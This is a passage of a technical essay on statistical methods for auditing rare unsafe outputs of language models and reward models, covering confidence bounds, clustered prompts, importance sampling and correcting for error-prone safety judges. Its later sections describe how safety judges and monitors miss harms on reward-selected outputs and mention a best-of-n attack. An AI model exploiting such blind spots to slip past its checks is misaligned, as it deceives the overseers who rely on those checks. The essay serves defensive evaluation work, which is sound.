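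Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. But the simulation spread true rates evenly between 0 and 1, so few were close to 0. At a true rate of 1%, 100 trials produce no failures 37% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate.

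Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, because Clopper-Pearson is usually wider than necessary. But the extra caution is useful for a safety claim based on zero failures. The one-sided 95% Wilson bound is about 2.7/T, and if the true rate equals that bound, there is a 6.7% chance of seeing no failures, rather than the intended 5%. The Bayesian bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(T+1)), which is practically the same as the Clopper-Pearson bound.

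### A million pairs, a hundred unsafe outputs

A few outputs make many unsafe-safe pairs, but pairs that share an output are not independent, so an estimate of the pairwise misranking rate θ can be much less precise than one from the same number of independent pairs. For example, a pool for one prompt with 100 unsafe and 10,000 safe outputs contains a million pairs. If θ is 5%, a million independent pairs would give a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, but the true standard error can be a hundred times larger.

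The pairs aren't independent because each unsafe output appears in 10,000 of them. If it scores above all the safe outputs, it adds 10,000 errors at once. As in the previous section, let V be the share of safe outputs that score below a given unsafe output. Let W be the share of unsafe outputs that score above a given safe one. Both average θ. For U unsafe and S safe outputs, ignoring ties, the variance of the estimate is:

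Var(θ̂) = [θ(1−θ) + (S−1)·Var(V) + (U−1)·Var(W)] / (U·S)

The first term is the variance of a single comparison. The second accounts for pairs that share an unsafe output, and the third for pairs that share a safe one. *The Fermi–Dirac distribution provides a calibrated probabilistic output for binary classifiers* gives the equivalent formula for the area under the ROC curve. In a large pool, the variance is close to Var(V)/U + Var(W)/S, so with 100 unsafe outputs and 10,000 safe ones, Var(V)/U usually makes up most of the variance.

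The standard error depends on the spread of V, as models A and B from earlier show. Both have θ = 5%. Under model A, V varies only between 0 and 0.1, and the standard error is 0.34 points. Under model B, V is 1 for 5% of the unsafe outputs and 0 for the rest, so estimating θ means counting how many of the 100 unsafe outputs outrank every safe one. The standard error is then √(0.05 × 0.95/100), or 2.2 points. With so many more safe outputs than unsafe ones, this is practically the worst case, because a quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of 5% varies most when it is always 0 or 1.

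Even with a million safe outputs, the standard error for model B would still be 2.2 points. Reducing it to half a point, or 10% of θ, takes 1,900 unsafe outputs. If 1% of the generator's outputs are unsafe, finding that many requires generating and labelling about 190,000 outputs.

To estimate Var(V) and Var(W) from the pool, one calculates each unsafe output's share of wins and each safe output's share of losses. DeLong's method, a standard way to calculate the variance of an area under the ROC curve, uses this idea. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains that the method leaves out the small term for single comparisons. DeLong's method has the same weakness as the normal interval when errors are rare. With only 20 unsafe outputs, there is a 36% chance that none of them wins under model B, in which case the estimated rate and standard error are both zero.

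### Many outputs from few prompts

Most audits use several prompts and several outputs or best-of-n runs for each. The results for one prompt tend to be similar, since some prompts produce unsafe outputs far more often than others. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this similarity. For yes-or-no labels, it is the share of total variance that comes from differences in failure rate between prompts. In the earlier example with an average rate of 1%, ρ is 0 if all prompts share that rate and 1 if a single prompt causes all the failures. In the second case, repeating a prompt adds no information.

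With c items per prompt, the variance of the average is larger than for independent items by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

1 + (c−1)ρ

For example, 500 prompts with 20 items each give 10,000 labels. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 6.7, so the labels carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. Treating all 10,000 as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow by a factor of 2.6.

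Miller found gaps of this size in real evaluations. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it made the standard error only 1.10 times as large. The correction adds up the deviations from the overall average within each passage before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction increase the standard error. When every passage has the same number of questions, this amounts to treating each passage's average as one observation.

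A safety test with 1,000 prompts may consist of 50 harmful requests, each reworded 20 times. A reward model that ranks outputs wrongly for one version may well do so for the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when calculating uncertainty.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on correct and incorrect answers to GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems built from templates. Accuracy on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. In the second case, intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true accuracy only 51% of the time. The correlation ρ was 0.74. On SWE-bench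 Verified, where programming tasks come from 12 software projects, ρ was only about 0.04.

Calculating the uncertainty from whole sources works poorly when there are few sources. Bootstrapped intervals contained the true accuracy 85% of the time with ten templates and only 53% of the time with two software projects. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from other problems or earlier evaluations and multiplying the width of the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. These wider intervals contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time for ordinary accuracy, but only 76% of the time, with ten templates, for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. Auditors should therefore be careful about using a ρ estimated from other data for statistics that depend on the best of several outputs.

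An audit with no failures provides no information about ρ. Suppose 500 prompts with 20 trials each produce no failures. If all 10,000 trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.03%. If each prompt either always failed or never did, the audit would amount to 500 trials, and the bound would be 0.6%. Without outside evidence about ρ, the safe figure to report is 0.6%, which is valid for any ρ because a prompt's chance of passing all 20 trials is never higher than its chance of passing one.

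### More prompts or more outputs?

The design effect also shows where extra effort helps most. With G prompts and c items each, the variance of the average is proportional to:

ρ/G + (1−ρ)/(G·c)

More items per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. In the example with ρ = 0.3, 500 prompts give an effective sample size of at most 500/0.3, or about 1,667 independent items, however many outputs the auditor draws. Twenty items per prompt already provide 90% of that maximum. Doubling to 40 items per prompt would raise the effective sample size from about 1,490 to 1,575, while doubling the prompts would raise it to 2,985.

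If new prompts cost nothing extra, for instance because they come from usage logs, one item per prompt is best. If each prompt takes work to write or check, the best number of items per prompt is:

c = √[(cost of a prompt / cost of an item) × (1−ρ)/ρ]

If a prompt costs ten times as much as an item, this gives about five items per prompt at ρ = 0.3 and 16 at ρ = 0.037. When each item is a full best-of-64 run, items cost more, so the best number per prompt is lower.

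The pool estimator needs at least n outputs per prompt. Any outputs beyond that can go toward more pools or larger ones. As we saw, a pool of 640 outputs is barely more precise for model B than ten separate best-of-64 runs. Spreading those 640 outputs over ten prompts, with 64 each, therefore estimates the average better, unless the prompts hardly differ.

Sampling more outputs per prompt makes sense if the auditor wants to know the failure rate on particular prompts. Twenty safe results on one prompt are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% on that prompt, even if the average over all prompts is estimated precisely. Sampling more outputs per prompt also helps when the sample already includes every prompt of interest.

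### Comparing two reward models

Comparing two reward models takes fewer samples if both score the same outputs. Suppose both models choose from the same 64 candidates for each of 3,000 prompts. The first chooses an unsafe output for 60 prompts (2.0%) and the second for 42 (1.4%). If these results came from separate sets of prompts, the 95% interval for the difference would be −0.05 to 1.25 points, so the second model might be no better than the first.

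But suppose that both models fail on 35 of the same prompts, so the first fails alone on 25 and the second fails alone on 7. The standard error of the difference falls from 0.33 to 0.19 points, and the interval becomes 0.23 to 0.97 points. An exact test, which remains valid for small counts, computes how often 32 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 25 to 7. This happens 0.2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

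Using the same candidates for both reward models also halves the number of outputs to generate, from 384,000 to 192,000. It can reduce labeling too, because when both models select the same output, its label can't change the difference between their unsafe selection rates. To estimate that difference, the auditor needs to label only the selected outputs that differ. Estimating either model's own rate still requires labels for the outputs that both models selected.

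*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates the smallest differences that can be detected between language models on HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. At an accuracy of around 50%, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 points for an unpaired comparison and about 8 for a paired one. Pairing and also averaging many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4 points, because much of the noise comes from the randomness of individual answers. Pairing by problem can't remove this randomness, since each language model has to write its own answers. Reward models, however, can score identical outputs, which removes much of it from the comparison without extra generation.

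Rare failures still require large samples. By Miller's formula, an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two models at the 5% significance level requires about 7.85σ²/δ² questions, where σ² is the variance of the paired difference. Suppose one reward model has an unsafe selection rate of 0.2% and the other 0.1%. If the second fails only on prompts where the first also fails, the test needs about 7,850 prompts. If they never fail on the same prompt, it needs about 23,500, or 1.5 million outputs at n = 64.

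The same approach works for θ. The variance of the difference between two estimates is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, as *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* sets out for medical tests. For one prompt, DeLong's test estimates both variances and the covariance from the shared pool. It then divides the difference by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution, as *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes. For an audit with many prompts, it is simpler to calculate the difference in θ for each prompt and take the standard error of those differences, which also accounts for clustering. Both methods need enough unsafe outputs that the two reward models rank differently, even if the pool contains many pairs.

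## How can rare failures be estimated with fewer samples?

Ordinary sampling takes so many draws because almost all of them are safe and add little information about the failures. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, in which unsafe outputs are common, and then corrects for the difference. This can reduce the number of draws needed from a million to a few hundred. But the estimate can be far too low even when its confidence interval is narrow and nothing else indicates a problem.

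### Reweighting the draws

Write g(y) for the probability that the generator produces output y, and q(y) for the probability that a second model, the proposal, produces it. H(y) is 1 if the output is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The auditor draws N outputs from the proposal, gives each one the weight w(y) = g(y)/q(y), and estimates the base unsafe rate p by:

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ w(y_i) · H(y_i)

An unsafe output that the proposal writes a thousand times as often as the generator therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased because q cancels when we average over everything the proposal can write:

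Σ q(y) · [g(y)/q(y)] · H(y) = Σ g(y) · H(y) = p

The proposal only has to give some probability to every unsafe output the generator can produce. The auditor also needs token probabilities from both models, because an output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities.

The best possible proposal is the generator's own distribution restricted to unsafe outputs, q(y) = g(y)H(y)/p. Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly because its formula contains the unknown p, but a practical proposal should aim to make all unsafe outputs more probable by the same factor, as this one does.

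Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts that correspond to these goals. In relative terms, the standard error is:

√([1 − r + χ²] / (r·N))

Here r is the share of the proposal's outputs that are unsafe, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different unsafe outputs. If r is 0.5 and χ² is zero, 100 draws give a relative standard error of 10%, no matter how small p is. When p is 0.01%, ordinary sampling needs almost a million draws for the same precision.

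Keeping χ² small is the difficult part, because small differences in token probabilities multiply over a long text. If the proposal makes each token of a 200-token unsafe output 5% less probable than the generator does, the output's weight is about 28,500.

A few weights of that kind can ruin the estimate. Suppose one output in 10,000 is unsafe, and half of these are blunt and half are subtle. The proposal produces blunt unsafe outputs half the time but subtle ones only once in a million draws, so a blunt output has a weight of 0.0001 and a subtle one has a weight of 50. An audit with 500 draws typically gets about 250 blunt outputs and no subtle ones. It then estimates p at 0.005%, half the true rate, with a 95% interval of about 0.0046% to 0.0054%. Roughly one audit in 2,000 draws a subtle output, which raises its estimate to 10%.

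The average over all such audits is correct, as the proof shows, but almost no single audit comes close to the correct value. The true standard error is 0.22 percentage points, a thousand times the estimate from a typical audit's own data. It is also five times the standard error of 500 ordinary draws, so using this proposal is worse than ordinary sampling.

### Harmful outputs from five models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to 313 queries from StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests that a model should refuse. They used no jailbreaks. For reference, they drew 10,000 outputs per query from each of five models and judged every output with a language model trained for that task. They also produced one output per query by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

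| Model | Queries with a harmful output, greedy | Queries with at least one in 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A single greedy output is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can respond harmfully to a query. The number of draws can even change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful outputs to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B with few draws, but to more of them after about 1,000 draws per query. But the right-hand column is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe output in 10,000 would flag at least one output for 63% of queries whose outputs were all safe.

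The proposal is a modified version of the target model that is more prone to unsafe outputs. To keep the weights moderate, the method can blend the modified model with the target model, or switch to the target model partway through an output. Tokens written after the switch have the same probability under the proposal and the target model, so they don't affect the weight. For each target model, the team used a tenth of the queries to choose a single proposal.

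With 1,000 importance-sampling draws per query, most estimates were close to the reference values from 10,000 ordinary draws. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling matches the accuracy of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws. They say 500 draws are enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. At that rate, 500 ordinary draws would include at least one harmful output only about 5% of the time. In smaller tests on flattery and made-up facts, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and it helped most when the behaviour was rare.

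The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. The comparison leaves out every query with no harmful output in its 10,000 reference draws, which is 82% of queries for Olmo-3-7B. The remaining reference values are imprecise. One harmful output in 10,000 draws gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴, but the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.025 to 5.6 times that value. Leaving out these queries also biases the reference values upwards. If the true rate is 10⁻⁴, the reference draws contain at least one harmful output 63% of the time, and in those cases the reference estimate averages 1.6 × 10⁻⁴.

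Some of the published estimates are far too small to check in this way. For one query, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², or one harmful output in 200 billion draws. Harmful outputs may really be that rare, or the proposal may have missed the usual ways Phi-4 would produce them. Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of the query, and rewording the query can change the rate by orders of magnitude.

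Yang and colleagues tested estimates of smaller probabilities against more reliable references, using more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. They trained the proposal to produce the target event more often, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. For events defined by whether certain tokens appear in the text, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, even counting the training. Precision was still modest. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 128 draws per estimate gave errors of up to a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs. The events were chosen because their probabilities could be verified, so the results don't show how well the method finds all the forms that a harmful reply can take.

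### From the base rate to the unsafe selection rate

Angell and colleagues estimate p, the rate at which a generator produces unsafe outputs, without using a reward model. For very rare failures, this estimate may be all an auditor needs. The unsafe selection rate A_n is at most n·p, so if p is one in a million, A_64 is at most 0.0064% for any reward model. When this limit is too loose, the auditor can estimate A_n itself by also using the reward model's scores.

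As we saw, A_n is the average of the unsafe label H over the generator's outputs, weighted by n·u^(n−1). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) gives the same weight. Write F(S) for the quantile u of an output with score S. If the draws come from a proposal instead of the generator, each one also needs the weight w:

A_n = n · E[w · H · F(S)^(n−1)]

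The average E is over draws from the proposal, but F has to describe the original generator. To estimate it, the auditor draws M ordinary outputs from the generator and scores them. If L_i of them score below the i-th proposal draw, the estimate is:

Â_n = (n/N) · Σ w_i · H_i · C(L_i, n−1) / C(M, n−1)

The last fraction is an unbiased estimate of F(S_i)^(n−1), as in the doubly robust method, so the whole estimate is unbiased if M is at least n − 1 and the two sets of draws are independent. The formula assumes no ties. With ties, n·F^(n−1) becomes [(F⁺)ⁿ − Fⁿ]/(F⁺ − F), where F is the share scoring strictly lower and F⁺ is the share scoring lower or equal.

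This derivation is untested. Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the rank part from ordinary draws, and Angell and colleagues use weights from an unsafe proposal, but no published work appears to combine the two.

The combination could save many samples for Model B from earlier, whose A_64 is 3.15%. Suppose a proposal produces the high-scoring unsafe outputs in 10% of draws, instead of 1 in 2,000, and keeps their relative probabilities the same. Then 900 proposal draws and 1,000 ordinary draws give a relative standard error of about 10%, while direct best-of-64 runs would need about 197,000 outputs for the same precision. The ordinary draws need scores but no safety labels, and the auditor can usually skip labels for low-scoring proposal draws too, because they contribute so little to the estimate.

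However, a proposal that works well for estimating p can work badly for A_n. The best proposal for A_n produces each unsafe output in proportion to g·H·F^(n−1), which favours the outputs that best-of-n would return. A model that only refuses less often may mostly write crude replies that score badly. Suppose that, under model B, the proposal reproduces all the low-scoring unsafe outputs but never writes a high-scoring one. The estimate of p averages 0.95%, close to the true 1%, but the estimate of A_64 is practically zero instead of 3.15%. An auditor who checked the proposal only by comparing its estimate of p with one from ordinary sampling would almost certainly approve it.

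### Estimating without seeing a failure

Importance sampling has to produce unsafe outputs before it can count them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether one could estimate the probability without finding any. They studied a narrower setting than a safety audit, in which the inputs were random strings of tokens, the model always chose its most probable next token, and the rare event was its choosing one particular token. For models with one to four layers, they picked tokens whose probabilities, estimated from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then had only 65,536 model calls per token.

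One group of methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that trigger the token. The other fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated it to the rare event. The better extrapolation method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so it can pair any first part with any second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling gave better estimates overall, but Wu and Hilton describe cases where it would fail. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a given hash would be infeasible, but one could easily estimate that hash's probability by treating the output as random.

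Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reran the comparison and found that the ranking of methods depends on the error measure. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor doesn't know. Parulekar and Liu's measure stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

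They also introduced a method that moves towards the rare event in stages. If each of six stages has a 10% chance of leading to the next, the event has a probability of one in a million, and each stage's probability is easy to estimate. With equal penalties for underestimates and overestimates, this method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, the older extrapolation method did better because its estimates tend to be too high. The second ranking is probably more relevant to a safety audit, although consistent overestimates are still errors. The reference values are noisy here too, because at a probability of 10⁻⁹ even 2³² inputs contain only about four hits, which gives a relative standard error of 48%.

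Other methods need no proposal but still sample whole outputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) draws only from the original model and repeatedly shifts sampling towards unfinished outputs that seem likely to end in the rare event. This avoids building an unsafe model, but it can save few samples if an output looks harmless until its last few words. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly changes an existing output and favours changes that bring it closer to the event. Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, and it never reached them.

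### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Another approach uses an unsafe variant without reweighting its outputs. At each token, it mixes the original model's scores for the possible next tokens with the variant's. The auditor measures the unsafe rate for several mixes in which failures are common enough to measure, plots the logarithm of the rate against the original model's share, and extends a straight line through the points to 100%. For example, if the rate is 10%, 1% and 0.1% when the original's share is 40%, 60% and 80%, the line predicts 0.01% for the original alone. This can take far fewer samples than drawing from the original until it fails. However, the straight line is an empirical pattern and is not guaranteed to continue to 100%.

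This method can give a wrong estimate if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the original gives polite unsafe replies once in 10,000 draws and blunt ones once in a million, while the variant gives only blunt ones. In the mixes where failures are common, nearly all of them are blunt. The line then ends near one in a million, a hundred times too low, because the polite replies appear only as the mix approaches the original.

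A possible remedy is to limit how much more probable the mix can make any token than the original does. Multiplying these limits over a whole output gives the largest factor by which the mix can increase the probability of any failure. If that factor is 1,000 and the mix is unsafe 5% of the time, the original must be unsafe at least 0.005% of the time. This is a useful way to build a proposal for importance sampling, but it doesn't fix the extrapolation. It also gives only a lower limit on the unsafe rate, so it can show that the rate is too high but not that it is acceptably low.

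### Checking what the proposal missed

The same weakness lets importance sampling fail without warning. If the proposal distribution never produces one kind of unsafe output, the sample won't show that it is missing, and the confidence interval will reflect only the variation among the kinds it does produce. The available checks detect some of these failures.

The usual check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each unsafe draw. It drops when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In the example with blunt and subtle outputs, the typical audit has about 250 unsafe draws with equal weights, so its effective sample size is also 250, the highest possible. Yang and colleagues use this measure while training their proposal, but they note that the observed weights can't confirm that the proposal covers outputs nobody has seen. In their toy example, most batches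 of draws missed the neglected region, which made the proposal look much more even than it was.

The weights of all draws, safe and unsafe, should also average 1, because the generator's probabilities add up to 1. A much lower average suggests that the proposal rarely produces outputs that make up a large share of the generator's. But if the proposal never produces a kind of output that has a probability of 0.005% under the generator, the expected average falls only to 0.99995, which is indistinguishable from 1 in any realistic sample.

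A more direct check uses harmful outputs from other sources, such as a red team, user complaints or ordinary draws from the generator. The auditor can calculate their weights from the token probabilities of both models, without sampling them from the proposal. In the example, a single subtle output would be enough to expose the problem, because its weight would be 50, half a million times that of a blunt one. For A_n, the test cases should include unsafe outputs with high scores. The check covers only kinds of failure that someone has already found, and finding a subtle output by ordinary sampling would take about 20,000 draws on average.

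Comparing estimates from several proposals built in different ways can also help. If the estimates disagree by more than chance would explain, at least one proposal is missing relevant outputs. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing was missed, because proposals derived from the same unsafe model may all miss the same outputs.

Drawing a fixed share of the outputs from the original generator guarantees a limit on the weights. If a tenth of the outputs come from the generator and the rest from the proposal, and the weights use the combined probability 0.1·g + 0.9·q, no weight can exceed 10. This limit requires each output to be drawn entirely from one model or the other. Angell and colleagues instead blend the models token by token, which keeps the weights finite, but with a 10% share for the original generator, the limit for a 200-token output would be 10²⁰⁰.

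Even with whole outputs, the guarantee is only as strong as the ordinary draws from the generator allow. If about 50 of 500 draws come from the generator, a kind of unsafe output that never appears could still have a probability of up to about 6%, the same bound as from 50 ordinary draws alone. Ruling out unknown kinds of failure with probabilities above 0.01% would still take about 30,000 draws from the generator. An estimate of zero from a proposal without such a safeguard gives no upper bound.

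## What do faulty safety labels do to the estimate?

The sample sizes so far assume that the safety judge labels every output correctly. Real judges make mistakes, and when unsafe outputs are rare, a judge that is right 99% of the time can make the measured unsafe rate ten times too high. On the outputs that best-of-n returns, the same judge can also make the estimate far too low.

### More false alarms than failures

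A judge's sensitivity, Se, is the probability that it labels an unsafe output unsafe. Its specificity, Sp, is the probability that it labels a safe output safe, so 1 − Sp is its false positive rate. With a base unsafe rate of p, the judge reports on average:

reported rate = Se·p + (1 − Sp)·(1 − p)

Suppose p is 0.1%, the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 99%. Among 100,000 outputs, the judge flags 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. The reported rate is 1.09%, and only about one flag in twelve is correct.

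The missed failures hardly matter here, because they lower the reported rate by only 0.01 percentage points. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. They point out that if the true share is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Many detectors are much worse. One detector of hijacked AI agents in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) has a respectable area under the ROC curve of 0.879, but if one case in 1,000 were an attack, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

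False positives also distort the pairwise misranking rate θ. In the example, about 92% of the outputs labelled unsafe are actually safe. If their scores are typical of safe outputs, they will outscore other safe outputs half the time, and a reward model with a true θ of 5% would appear to have a θ of about 46%.

### Correcting for known error rates

If we know the judge's error rates, we can solve the formula for p. The result is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

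p̂ = (reported rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this gives (1.089% − 1%) / 0.89 = 0.1%, the true rate. But the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a small error in either has a large effect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance. Write f for the reported rate among N outputs, and suppose people have labelled m₀ safe and m₁ unsafe outputs to measure the judge's error rates:

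Var(p̂) ≈ [f(1−f)/N + (1−p)²·Sp(1−Sp)/m₀ + p²·Se(1−Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With 10,000 outputs and perfect labels, the standard error would be 0.03 percentage points. With the faulty judge, it is 0.12 points, even if we know the judge's error rates exactly. If we have to estimate the specificity from 1,000 safe outputs, the standard error rises to 0.37 points, and the 95% interval runs from zero to about 0.8%. The estimate can be negative, and rounding it up to zero is reasonable, but that zero is not evidence of safety.

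People can often get a better estimate by labelling the outputs directly. At p = 0.1%, direct labelling takes about 100,000 human labels to reach a relative standard error of 10%. Measuring this judge's error rates well enough to reach the same precision takes about 1.26 million human labels on randomly drawn outputs. By Lee and colleagues' criterion, a judge with 90% sensitivity saves human labels at this p only if its false positive rate is below about 0.07%. They also tested seven language-model judges on people's preferences between chatbot replies, where failures aren't rare, and none was accurate enough to beat human labelling alone.

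The same problem affects pass-or-fail tests. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the highest acceptable failure rate into the rate that the judge would report, then lowers this limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge. Its main illustration uses a limit of 25%, where the method can work well. For a limit of 0.1%, our judge would report a failure rate of 1.09% for a system at the limit and 1% for a system that never fails. The auditor would need human labels on about 34,000 safe outputs to give the perfect system even a 50% chance of passing. If people instead labelled about 3,000 of the system's outputs directly, it would pass every time.

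Small calibration sets are common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar. On pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labeled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar. The paper's intervals correctly allow for uncertainty in both rates. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate from about 0.7% to 9%, a range too wide for estimating a failure rate of 0.1%.

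### Winners are not ordinary outputs

To correct an estimate of the unsafe selection rate A_n for the judge's errors, we need the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the outputs the reward model selects. These can differ from its sensitivity and specificity on ordinary outputs, because the selected outputs are those the reward model scores highly. If the judge was trained on data similar to the reward model's, it may miss the same harms as the reward model.

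Reward model B ranks 5% of unsafe outputs above every safe one and the rest below all of them. Suppose the judge correctly labels 94% of the low-scoring unsafe outputs but only 14% of the high-scoring ones. Its sensitivity is then 90% on ordinary outputs but 14% on winners at n = 64, because every unsafe winner is a high-scoring output. With a specificity of 99%, the judge labels 1.41% of winners unsafe, when the true rate is 3.15%. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the ordinary error rates makes the estimate worse, lowering it to 0.46%.

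Some evidence suggests that automated judges tend to make mistakes on the same outputs. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four language models with harmful requests, kept outputs that one automated judge had flagged, and had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs. On a subset with equal numbers of each, four other judges did little better than guessing. Three of them were 51% to 59% accurate, but only 17% to 30% accurate on outputs that all the other judges had got wrong.

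The first judge had already filtered out most of the easy cases, so these accuracies are not estimates for ordinary outputs. The study also didn't test whether reward models make the same mistakes as the judges. But one of its attacks, a form of best-of-n, draws up to 10,000 outputs and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful, and many of this attack's apparent successes were false positives. Selecting for high reward could instead produce false negatives, by favouring harmful outputs that both the reward model and the judge rate as good.

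Style could be one cause of faulty safety labels. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of outputs could raise a safety judge's rate of missed harms by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. A reward model that favours such a style would pick more outputs in that style as winners.

Specificity can change too. The agent detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of those chosen to be difficult. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), monitors set to flag 1% of one collection of harmless prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another. If our judge's false positive rate were 2% instead of the assumed 1%, and the true rate were 0.1%, the corrected estimate would be about 1.2%.

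Comparing two reward models adds another risk, because one model's winners may be easier to judge than the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem using two language models' answers to test questions, which were labeled for correctness rather than safety. On biology questions, Se + Sp − 1 for one judge was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Using the same error rates for both models can reverse a comparison. In one case, the estimated difference was confidently negative although the true difference was positive.

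### Checking winners by hand

The simplest remedy is to have people label a random sample of the winners. If their labels are correct, the share they label unsafe is an unbiased estimate of A_n, however bad the judge is. The judge's labels can still help reduce noise in the estimate.

One way is to have people check every winner that the judge flagged and a random sample of the others. The estimate of A_n is then:

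(share flagged) × (unsafe share of flagged) + (share not flagged) × (unsafe share of not flagged)

With model B and 10,000 winners, the judge would flag about 141, and people would find 44 of them unsafe. People would find about 27 more unsafe outputs among 1,000 of the remaining winners. The estimate would be 0.44% + 2.71% = 3.15%, which is the correct rate. Checking only the flagged winners would have given 0.44%.

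Prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced, is another way to combine the two kinds of label. It starts with the judge's reported rate on a large set of winners. It then adds the average difference between the human label and the judge's label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) on a smaller random set that has both:

Â_n = (judge's rate on the large set) + (average of human label − judge's label on the small set)

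The judge's average error cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples the estimate also has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator. But with a bad judge, it can be noisier than an estimate from the human labels alone. To prevent this, *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the judge's labels by a factor λ, which is close to 1 for an excellent judge and close to 0 for a useless one. The estimate stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026).

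The table gives standard errors in percentage points for model B at n = 64. The judge has a specificity of 99% and labels 10,000 winners. In the first three rows, people label 1,000 other winners, and in the second and third rows the judge labels those 1,000 too. In the last row, people check every winner the judge flagged among the 10,000, plus 1,000 that it did not flag.

| Method | Judge catches 14% of unsafe winners | Judge catches 90% |
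|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Checking all flagged winners and 1,000 others | 0.51 | 0.24 |

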